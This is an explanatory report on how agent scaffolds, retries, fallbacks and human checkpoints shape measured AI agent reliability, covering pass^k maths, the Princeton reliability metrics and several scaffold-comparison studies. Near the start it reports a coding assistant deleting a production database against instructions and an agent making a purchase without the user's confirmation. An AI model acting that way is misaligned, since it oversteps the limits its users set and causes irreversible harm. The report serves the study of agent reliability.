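# How retries, fallbacks and human checkpoints affect the measured reliability of AI agents

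## What is an agent's scaffold, and how is reliability measured?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over several steps. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as querying a database, running code or sending an email, and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next step. Engineers call this software the scaffold, and many sources call it a harness. It supplies the model's instructions and tools, controls what information the model receives, handles errors and determines when the agent stops.

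Companies already let agents modify code, manage databases and serve customers, and these agents sometimes fail badly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases. An assistant from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Engineers guard against such failures partly with better models and partly with more careful scaffolds, which repeat failed steps, switch to alternatives or wait for a person's approval. These features can change an agent's test score, but evaluators often report the score under the model's name alone.

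### One refund request, step by step

For example, a customer might ask an airline's agent to refund a $620 ticket. The scaffold combines her message with the airline's refund policy and a list of tools, then sends the text to the model, a step known as a model call. The model replies with a request to look up her booking. The scaffold carries out the request by querying the booking database, which is known as a tool call. The database does not respond in time, so the scaffold receives a timeout error instead of the booking.

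What happens next depends heavily on how the scaffold is written. A crude scaffold passes the error to the model, which may well tell the customer that she has no booking. Rabanser and colleagues describe this kind of brittle agent, which treats a temporary fault as a definitive answer. A better scaffold waits a moment and sends the query again. Repeating a step after it fails is called a retry. The step can be one database query or the whole task, in which case the scaffold discards the failed attempt and starts over.

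A scaffold can retry a failed attempt only if it can tell that the attempt failed. A timeout is easy to recognise, but a refund of the wrong amount raises no error, so the scaffold needs a checker to catch it. A checker is whatever decides whether an attempt is good enough to accept, and it can be a test, a rule, another model or a person.

Suppose the second and third queries also time out. The scaffold then needs a fallback, which is what it does when the first method fails. It might query a backup copy of the bookings, hand the conversation to a different model, or queue the request and tell the customer it has done so. It might also abstain, which means ending the task by design without an answer or action.

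Here the backup works, the booking turns up, the policy allows the refund, and the model requests the payment. But the airline requires a supervisor to approve any refund above $500 (Rabanser and colleagues use the same rule as an example), so the scaffold stops and waits. This is a human checkpoint, a point where the agent stops until a person approves, corrects or answers. The supervisor approves, the scaffold issues the refund, and the model writes a confirmation.

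An engineer can add or change retries, fallbacks and human checkpoints without changing the model. Without them, the same model might have told the same customer that her booking did not exist.

To measure how often the agent gets this right, an evaluator needs a second layer of software, called the evaluation harness. It sets up a practice database and a simulated customer, starts the agent, records what it does, and compares the final database with the correct one. The airline uses the scaffold, which is part of the agent, but not the evaluation harness. Many people call both a "harness", so it helps to check which one an author means.

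### Counting successes over repeated runs

A run is one complete attempt at a task, as the evaluator counts it. The repeated database queries above all sit inside a single run. One run tells an evaluator rather little, because the same agent on the same task can succeed today and fail tomorrow. Suppose, then, that the evaluator puts the refund request to the agent five times, and the agent correctly pays out in three runs and wrongly refuses in two. Write n for the number of runs and c for the number of successes, so n = 5 and c = 3. Three measures are in common use:

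- pass@1 = c / n, the average share of single runs that succeed. This is ordinary accuracy.
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that all k runs succeed.

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Both of the longer formulas come from plain counting. Five runs contain ten different pairs. Only one pair consists of the two failures, so nine pairs in ten include a success, and pass@2 is 0.9. Three pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. The same counting for every k gives:

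| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

To score a whole benchmark, the evaluator computes each figure for every task and averages it across tasks. One average estimates the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds, and the other estimates the share on which all k runs succeed.

Counting gives the right answer on average, provided the runs are independent. Squaring the success rate of 0.6 would give 0.36 for pass^2, but this method gives answers that are too high on average because the success rate is itself a noisy estimate from five runs. Counting only works when k is no larger than n. At k = n, the estimate for a single task is also very coarse, since pass^5 from five runs is either 0 or 1.

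The right measure depends on who uses the agent. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, while an airline that must give every customer the right answer needs pass^k with a large k.

Two agents can have the same accuracy but differ in how consistently they succeed. Suppose both have a pass@1 of 60%. If one always solves the same 60 out of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40, its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%. If the other has a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass@5 is 99% and its pass^5 is about 8%. Real agents fall somewhere in between. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites results from τ-bench in which agents with a pass@1 of 60% may show only 25% consistency over several trials. Yao and colleagues published τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, together with pass^k in 2024.

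### The framework of Rabanser and colleagues

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the most thorough attempt so far to measure agent reliability separately from accuracy. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, cars and process control think about dependable systems, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way each time, robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions get worse, predictability is whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and safety is how little damage its failures do. They divide these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

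Outcome consistency measures how far repeated runs of a task agree on success or failure, whichever it is. Let p be the share of runs of a task that succeed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Divide the variance by that maximum, subtract the result from 1, and the algebra collapses:

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The agent's consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all of them fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. The refund agent succeeded in three of its five runs, so it scores 0.04, the lowest possible score for five runs.

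This score depends on the number of runs. An agent whose true chance of success on a task is one half should score 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck. With three runs it averages 0.33. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

Older outcome-consistency scores are also not comparable with current ones. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that accompanies the study, the first version of the formula contained a statistical error that gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. The old scores therefore amounted to the share of tasks whose runs all agreed. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report a range of 30% to 75% for these old scores in *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the draft.

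Two further metrics compare the paths an agent takes in different runs. The first measures whether it uses the same kinds of action in the same proportions, and the second measures whether it takes them in the same order. An agent that always reads files, edits them and runs tests, but in a different order each time, scores well on the first and badly on the second.

The last consistency metric covers resources. For each resource r, take the coefficient of variation over repeated runs, CV = σ/μ, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Then average over the resources and apply an exponential:

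resource consistency = exp(−average of CV over resources)

If costs and times typically vary by a quarter of their mean, the score is about 0.78, and if they vary by half, it is about 0.61. Princeton University's *Methodology* lists the resources as cost, time, number of calls to the model provider, number of actions, errors, and delay per call. *Methodology* includes failed runs in the calculation, but the paper's appendix includes only successful ones. This difference would matter for a scaffold with many retries, because its failed runs may be its most expensive.

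Robustness is a ratio. The evaluator measures accuracy under normal conditions, Acc₀, then makes conditions worse and measures again:

robustness = min(Acc under the changed condition / Acc₀, 1)

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as the ratio of an agent's accuracy with a change to its accuracy without it, and they compute this ratio for three kinds of change. Fault robustness uses injected tool failures, such as timeouts and server errors. Environment robustness uses harmless format changes, such as a renamed field or a different date style. Prompt robustness uses rephrased instructions with the same meaning. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9. The ratio does not reflect the starting accuracy, so an agent that stays at 20% has perfect robustness.

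For predictability, the researchers have the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration is high when tasks that the agent rates at 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination is high when the agent gives higher ratings to the tasks it got right than to those it got wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always answers "70%" has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its ratings are useless for picking out the failures. The Brier score, based on the squared gap between confidence and result, penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

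Safety here covers only compliance and harm severity. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent follows all of a fixed set of rules, such as verifying the caller's identity. Harm severity is a score for how bad any violations are. A language model judges both, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge has reliability problems of its own.

The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The score excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of metrics and weights is partly subjective.

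### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline portion of τ-bench, from which they used 26 of the original 50 tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. The protocol called for five runs of each task, plus separate runs with five rephrasings, with injected faults and with changed formats.

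The researchers set the model's temperature to zero where they could. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Even at zero, outputs vary between runs because of rounding in parallel arithmetic and the shifting load on the provider's servers. They warn that a temperature of zero may overstate the agents' reliability, since some need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

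Their main finding is that reliability improved only a little over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton University reports that the newest models on the tracker (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) show a clear jump in accuracy, but that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

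On τ-bench, accuracy rose from 60.3% in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 79.5% in Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and overall reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89. The error rate fell by about half and the shortfall from perfect reliability by about two fifths, so by this measure reliability did not lag far behind accuracy. But most of the reliability improvement came from predictability, which rose from 0.695 to 0.844, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829.

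Even that last change, in consistency, may reflect a single task. The published figures fit three runs per task rather than five, because 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs. Five runs per task would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores one ninth, so the two consistency scores correspond to six mixed tasks for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5.

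By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 must have solved 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks in all three runs, and GPT-5.5 18 or 19, so pass^3 rose by at least 19 percentage points. That gain would matter a great deal to an airline, but outcome consistency misses most of it, because a task that goes from always failing to always succeeding counts as perfectly consistent both before and after.

Weak agents can also score well on outcome consistency. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the oldest model in the study an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.761, not far below GPT-5.5's. On GAIA, Princeton University's *Benchmark* gives the same outcome consistency, 0.84, to the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%). Outcome consistency is not quite independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics that way. An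 average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)², which is 0.55 at 12.9% accuracy. Outcome consistency is only informative alongside accuracy or pass^k, which combines the two.

The agents are still inconsistent. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.60, so it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on many of the same questions. Rabanser and colleagues also find that agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order, and that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs can vary more.

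Fault robustness looks much better. Averaged over both benchmarks, twelve of the fifteen agents on the tracker score 0.95 or higher, though one agent, whose figures match GPT-5.2's, scores only 0.62 on GAIA. The software that injected the faults also retried the affected calls, so agents with high scores may not have recovered on their own.

Agents' performance drops more when their instructions are rephrased than when their tools break. The rephrasings imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, but kept all the information. Most of the leading models coped on τ-bench, but on GAIA nine of the fifteen agents lost more than 15% of their accuracy, and the worst lost about a third. Rabanser and colleagues think the results differ because an agent that misreads an airline request still has only a few possible actions, while one that misreads a research question can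 start a different search altogether.

Calibration improved markedly in recent models, and Claude models did best. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse at distinguishing their correct answers from their incorrect ones. Safety rule violations became much rarer. The τ-bench judge found at least one violation in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's tasks and in 6% of GPT-5.5's. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

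An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, so Rabanser and colleagues agree that high enough accuracy would make an agent reliable, but they argue that current agents are far from that point. In *New Paper*, they put the accuracy needed for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%. At a given lower accuracy, an agent that fails on a known set of tasks is much easier to deploy than one that fails at random. They also concede that reliability can still be improving fast even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their early data would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect progress to be linear, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

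The scaffold is a more serious obstacle to reading these results as facts about models. When the Princeton group audited the scaffold they used for GAIA, they found that agents could get the correct answers from a stray file and from copies of the dataset on the web. They also found that a missing software component made the agent fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. Such a bug lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency, because failing every time counts as perfect agreement, and neither effect comes from the model. If any of the older models' scores predate the repairs, part of the apparent progress on GAIA is due to the scaffold.

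The group fixed the problems it found, but a larger gap remains because the study used only one scaffold for each benchmark. The τ-bench scaffold was a simple tool-calling program, and the GAIA scaffold was a general-purpose loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. Rabanser and colleagues chose scaffolds that perform well and say that others "could yield qualitatively different reliability profiles". They plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, two widely used coding scaffolds. One result on Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard gives reason to expect a difference, because changing the scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 drastically raised its accuracy on a benchmark named CORE-Bench.

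## How much do results change when only the scaffold changes?

The CORE-Bench result covers one model on one benchmark. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) is much broader, comparing twelve models on five scaffolds over 53,100 runs. The scaffolds' average scores differed little, ranging from 42.9% to 45.2%, but the choice of scaffold often made a large difference to individual models. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from 4 to 18 percentage points, and some pairs of models swapped order in the ranking depending on the scaffold.

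Other studies report results ranging from no detectable difference to gaps of more than 40 points. All of them swap the whole scaffold, which changes the prompts, tools, error handling and context management together. They can't isolate the effect of a retry or a fallback, but they show how much a model's published score depends on the software around the model.

### ShellBench

Koc and colleagues grouped about 10.5 million requests to personal assistants by similarity, and developers turned common kinds into 100 tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for four people or replying to a clinic about an appointment. The agent works in a folder of realistic files (median 188), some of which are outdated or contradict each other.

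A run passes only if it meets every requirement. For 90 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also one of the tested models, judges a list of yes-or-no criteria. Code grades the other ten. Each model attempted each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, which makes 900 runs for every pairing of a model with a scaffold. Only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the Hermes scaffold is missing. These are the pass@1 scores (%) for six of the models, with the average over the eleven models that ran in every scaffold:

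| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0 | 54.6 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 54.1 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7 | 56.0 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 38.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.4 | 35.9 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 41.9 |
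| Average of 11 models | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) and Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) have almost the same overall score, but which one scores higher depends on the scaffold. Astra leads by 4.3 points in Pi, 4.7 in Codex and 2.4 in OpenClaw, but trails by 0.6 in Hermes and 7.6 in Claude Code. Random variation between attempts is unlikely to explain the reversal between Pi and Claude Code, because the standard deviation of these four scores over the three attempts is only 0.6 to 1.8 points. A different set of 100 tasks might still change the size of the gaps.

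This doesn't show up in the averages because large effects cancel out. Claude Code was the best scaffold for five of the twelve models and the worst for five others. Koc and colleagues attribute 95.7% of the variation in scores to the model and only 0.4% to the scaffold, but those shares depend on the models they chose, whose average scores range from 18.8% to 62.5%. Among the five best models, the model's share falls to 65.6% and the scaffold's rises to 16.5%.

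Some of the low scores come from runs that left no files. Koc and colleagues count a run as leaving no files if it failed every criterion, as 18.9% of the Claude Code runs by Meta's Muse Wonder Full did. About 47% of the model's other Claude Code runs passed, close to its average of 49.7% in the other four scaffolds. Gemini 4 Carbon's low scores in Pi and Claude Code also disappear when runs that left no files are excluded. Such runs do not explain Astra's and Sol's low scores in Claude Code, because they made up at most 1% of those models' runs. The OpenAI models made far more tool calls in Claude Code, 144% to 184% above their own averages, but Koc and colleagues do not establish why they also failed more often there.

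Safety hardly differed between scaffolds. Some criteria concern harm, such as exposing private information or recommending a duplicate payment. The share of runs that failed at least one of these criteria ranged from 14.5% in Codex to 17.5% in Claude Code. When Koc and colleagues left out the runs without files, the range narrowed to between 14.3% and 14.7%. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study of 62,808 runs by Gringras that also found small scaffold effects on safety benchmarks when the test format stayed the same.

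The order of the top four scaffolds means very little. OpenClaw finished first by a hundredth of a point. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and several co-authors maintain OpenClaw. The order also depends on the grading rules. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right venue but only 152 passed, mostly because the failed runs did not name the files they relied on. When the researchers dropped the criteria about naming sources and avoiding stale information, Codex moved from fourth to first and OpenClaw from first to fourth, while Claude Code stayed last.

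### Faulty connections

A poor connection between the evaluation harness and a scaffold can produce a much larger gap in scores than any real difference between scaffolds. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, with a benchmark of 350 real bug reports and feature requests from 43 software projects. The agent changes the code, and the harness runs the project's tests on its patch, a file that lists the changed lines in a strict format.

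OpenClaw was first tested with a minimal adapter that left the model to write the patch itself. It solved 19.3% of the tasks, and 69.1% of its patches were so badly formatted that the evaluation harness could not apply them. With the full adapter, which let the model edit the files and then generated the patch automatically, the same model in the same scaffold solved 71.2%. About 62% of the patches that applied with the minimal adapter solved the task, so most of the 52-point gap came from formatting rather than bug-fixing ability. An earlier version of the paper reported 19.1% and 73.4%, and other papers still cite those figures.

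Zheng and colleagues compared seven scaffolds, all properly connected, on three models and ran each combination three times. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 10.2 points with GLM 5.1, 10.2 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 24.3 with Qwen 3.6-flash. The earlier version reported a gap of 27.4 points between five scaffolds. GenericAgent came last with all three models, but it was also the cheapest each time, at no more than about a third of the top scaffold's cost. Meta-Harness was a version of GenericAgent that the researchers had automatically improved on the test tasks. Without these two scaffolds, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 5.6 and 10.3 points.

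Bugs can also hide a gap between scaffolds. Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, the research benchmark on which the Princeton group used only one. The simplest alternates between reasoning and acting, another plans before acting, and the third adds a separate rater that reviews progress. A software fault stopped many runs of the Claude models, mainly in the two more complex scaffolds. When those runs were counted as failures, the gap between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 was 13 points on the easier questions and 14 on the harder ones. Excluding them reduced the gap on the easier questions to 3 points and increased it on the harder ones to 28.

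The 28-point figure needs some caution. If the fault occurred mostly on difficult questions, leaving out those runs inflates the complex scaffolds' scores. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, including a web browser where the other two had web search, so the gap does not come from planning and rating alone.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) conducted 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. They warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is. They discarded a scaffold for τ-bench after an analysis of its logs revealed leaked data. That left only three of the nine benchmarks with two usable scaffolds, so HAL provides much less evidence about the effect of scaffolds than its number of runs suggests.

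### Models that do not suit a scaffold

Some gaps remain even when the connection works, because a model and a scaffold can be a bad match. The clearest example is *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026), which tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, and seven of the models on another 26 tasks with images or other media. A program awards partial credit for each completed part of a task, and any safety violation reduces the score to zero.

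For nine of the ten models, scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points on the 274 tasks. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In Goose, Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models read the same files through the command line. These failed calls affected only 33 of the 261 tasks the researchers inspected, so they can't explain the whole gap. In other runs, Qwen found the information it needed but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan. Gaps were even larger on the 26 media tasks, where Kimi-K3, for example, scored 28.1 in one scaffold and 72.7 in another, although one run on 26 tasks is weak evidence.

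A mismatch can also come from a single missing recovery step. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, using Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points on the 445 less difficult tasks. When one of the model's replies exceeded the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended with such a reply, and 33 of them failed.

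Of all the comparisons, this one comes closest to tracing a gap to a single error-handling feature, but the link is uncertain. When Liu and Han raised the length limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, an increase that could be due to chance. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, so it is not a weak scaffold in general.

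Studies disagree about whether better models are less sensitive to their scaffold. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds. In ShellBench, the typical gap was wider among the five best models (9.9 points) than among all eleven (6.2). Starace predicted smaller gaps for stronger models but found the opposite within the Claude family on harder questions, where the strongest model gained most from the complex scaffolds. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement. A weak model that passes 20% of tasks can lose at most 20 points, and partial credit can hide large differences in how often an agent completes a task.

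### Differences that may be noise

An agent's score varies between runs even when its setup stays the same. Liu and Han cite a study by Bjarnason and colleagues in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Someone who compares scaffolds by running each one once can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the scaffold.

Liu and Han reran their agents without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, two runs of the same agent typically disagreed on 13% of the tasks. Two runs of the same model in different scaffolds also disagreed on 13%, while two different models in the same scaffold disagreed on 26%. If a task succeeds with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Outcome consistency is 1 minus twice the disagreement rate, so a rate of 13% corresponds to an outcome consistency of about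 0.74.

On the larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han compared pairs of scaffolds running the same model. Eight of the twelve differences were within 5 points, even allowing for statistical uncertainty. Claude Code is a large commercial product and mini-SWE-agent is close to the simplest scaffold that works, yet their results differed by only 0.2 points when averaged over four models.

A single run can also mislead. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

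*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, but ran each combination only once, so it has no reruns to compare against. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of tasks in Goose, 50% in OpenCode and 50% in OpenHands-SDK, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%. Other papers often cite these gaps of 0 to 8 points, but the 95% interval for the largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points. The paper's separate breakdown of outcomes lists slightly fewer solved tasks for four of the six model-scaffold pairings, which would make the largest gap 10 points. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, so 50 tasks are too few to confirm an 8-point effect or rule out a larger one.

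METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, also found no clear advantage for specialised products. Its main measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose each action and several others rate the proposals.

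To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly resampled its results and recalculated both time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. METR tested slightly modified versions of Claude Code and Codex, with added retries for requests that timed out and messages about the remaining budget, so its results may not exactly match those of the products people use.

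### Tokens and cost

Vats and Golev's most striking result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Tokens are the small chunks of text by which providers bill for model use. If this result were right, two scaffolds with nearly equal scores could cost very different amounts to run.

The reported gap in token use between OpenCode and Goose is probably mostly an accounting difference. The published totals work out to only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn for Goose, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. An agent normally sends its instructions and the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Liu and Han found that the instructions and tool descriptions alone take about 800 tokens per step in mini-SWE-agent and 7,000 in OpenCode, so Goose's total can hardly include everything it sent. Vats and Golev argue that the ratio is robust because it is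 calculated from totals, but they also list differences in how scaffolds count tokens among the likely causes. In Harness-Bench, which counts tokens at the provider's end, OpenCode used only about 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose, though on different tasks.

More careful measurements still find real differences in cost:

- In ShellBench, the average run cost $0.29 in Pi and $0.53 in OpenClaw, although their average scores were equal.
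- Liu and Han found a difference of under 10% between the cheapest and most expensive scaffold for some models, and a factor of 3 to 4 for another.
- In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much in a scaffold called Nanobot as in OpenClaw, and fully completed fewer tasks (24.8% against 31.0%).

Using more tokens did not reliably improve results in any of these studies. A low token limit can still disadvantage a scaffold that needs more tokens, so METR checked whether its limit of 8 million had lowered Claude Code's results. Raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

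### The task and the scoring rule

A scaffold's advantage on one kind of task may not carry over to another. With the same model on the same benchmark, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks but by less than 2 points on the other 445. METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex offer little advantage on its tasks partly because their developers built them for people who check in as the agent works. No user was present in METR's tests, yet GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more for the user.

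The scoring rule can matter just as much. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same average score in Claude Code (71.6) and Hermes (71.2), but it fully completed 23.0% of tasks in Claude Code and 32.1% in Hermes. With GLM-5.3, the share of fully completed tasks ranged from 22.3% in Codex to 35.8% in OpenCode, although their average scores differed by less than 2 points. The choice between these scaffolds therefore matters much more to someone who needs the whole job done than to someone who can finish a partly completed report.

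The measured gap between scaffolds can change a lot, even between versions of the same benchmark. Liu and Han cite an earlier edition of Harness-Bench in which six scaffolds differed by 23.8 points when averaged over the same models. In the current edition, which has seven scaffolds, the corresponding gap is 6.6 points.

### Average success and repeated success

Most of these studies measure only how often an agent succeeds on average. The table lists the ones that score completed tasks, with the largest gap each found between two scaffolds on one model:

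| Study | Models × scaffolds | Runs per task | Largest gap (points) | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues | 12 × 5 | 9, over three effort levels | 17.9 | pass@3 and pass^3 |
| Liu and Han | 7 × 3 | 1 to 3 | 14 | agreement between reruns |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 × 7 | 3 | 24.3 | main results are averages |
| Starace | 5 × 3 | 3 | 28 | main results are averages |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 1 | 39.2, on the 274 tasks | none |
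| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 1 | 8 | none |

METR's note compares time horizons and doesn't measure repeated success. Starace and Zheng et al. both have three runs per task, so they could calculate pass^3 (the share of tasks an agent solves in all three runs) without new experiments. Liu and Han's main rerun figure pools the three scaffolds, so it shows how much agents' results vary between runs but not which scaffold makes them vary less.

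Of these, only ShellBench allows a comparison of repeated success (pass^3) between scaffolds, and the differences are larger than in average success (pass@1). Averaged over the eleven shared models, pass^3 is 30.7% in Pi, 30.3% in Hermes, 30.1% in Codex, 28.5% in OpenClaw and 24.5% in Claude Code. That is a range of 6.2 points, compared with 2.4 for pass@1. These averages have no published margin of error, so small differences among them may be chance.

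Which scaffold scores higher for the same model can also depend on which of the two measures is used. Claude Fable 5.2 passes slightly more single attempts in Claude Code than in Pi (63.0% against 61.0%), but it passes all three attempts less often (44.7% against 48.3%).

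## Do retries make an agent more consistent, or only more often successful?

Retries might partly explain why scaffolds differ in repeated success, because an agent with a second chance should fail less often. Whether retries also make the agent more consistent depends on what the scaffold repeats and how likely the agent was to succeed without them.

Engineers use the word "retry" for three things. The scaffold can resend a failed call unchanged, which removes random faults and usually makes an agent more consistent. It can also show the model the error message and let the model choose the next step. This sometimes fixes the problem and sometimes starts a loop. Or it can throw away the whole attempt and rerun the task until a checker accepts the result, which raises the success rate but can make the result on a hard task less predictable.

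Most of the evidence comes from calculations and from experiments on repeated attempts at maths and coding problems. Fewer experiments involve full agents, and none of those below measures the same agent's outcome consistency both with and without retries.

### Repeating a failed call

Suppose that an agent needs 20 calls to finish a task and that each call has a 5% chance of a temporary error. This rate is plausible, since *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) cites a survey by the monitoring company Datadog in which 5% of model calls returned errors. Without retries, only 36% of runs (0.95²⁰) would avoid an error. If the scaffold tries each call up to three times, the chance that all three attempts fail is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000, and more than 99% of runs would complete all 20 calls. If the agent made no other mistakes, its outcome consistency would rise from 0.08 to 0.99.

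Real errors cluster. A server that is overloaded now will probably still be overloaded a tenth of a second later, so scaffolds usually wait longer before each successive retry. If the error is permanent, such as an expired password, every retry will fail. The scaffold can make all these retries without showing them to the model, which complicates tests of fault robustness.

### Rerunning the task until a checker accepts

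Let p be the chance that one attempt is right. The checker accepts a right answer with chance a and a wrong one with chance f. The chance that it accepts an attempt at all is then

s = pa + (1 − p)f

The scaffold makes up to m attempts and stops at the first one the checker accepts. To return a right answer on attempt j, it must first have j − 1 rejections, each with chance 1 − s, and then a right answer that the checker accepts, with chance pa. Adding these chances for every j from 1 to m gives

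chance of returning a right answer = (pa / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^m)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which does not depend on m. The second is the chance that the checker accepts an answer within m attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a scaffold that makes all m attempts and then picks one of the accepted answers at random.

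Take the refund agent from earlier, which is right 60% of the time, and add a checker that accepts 95% of right refunds and 30% of wrong ones. Then s = 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69, and the possible results are:

| Scaffold | Right | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checker | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| One attempt, with checker | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Up to three attempts | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
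| No limit on attempts | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |

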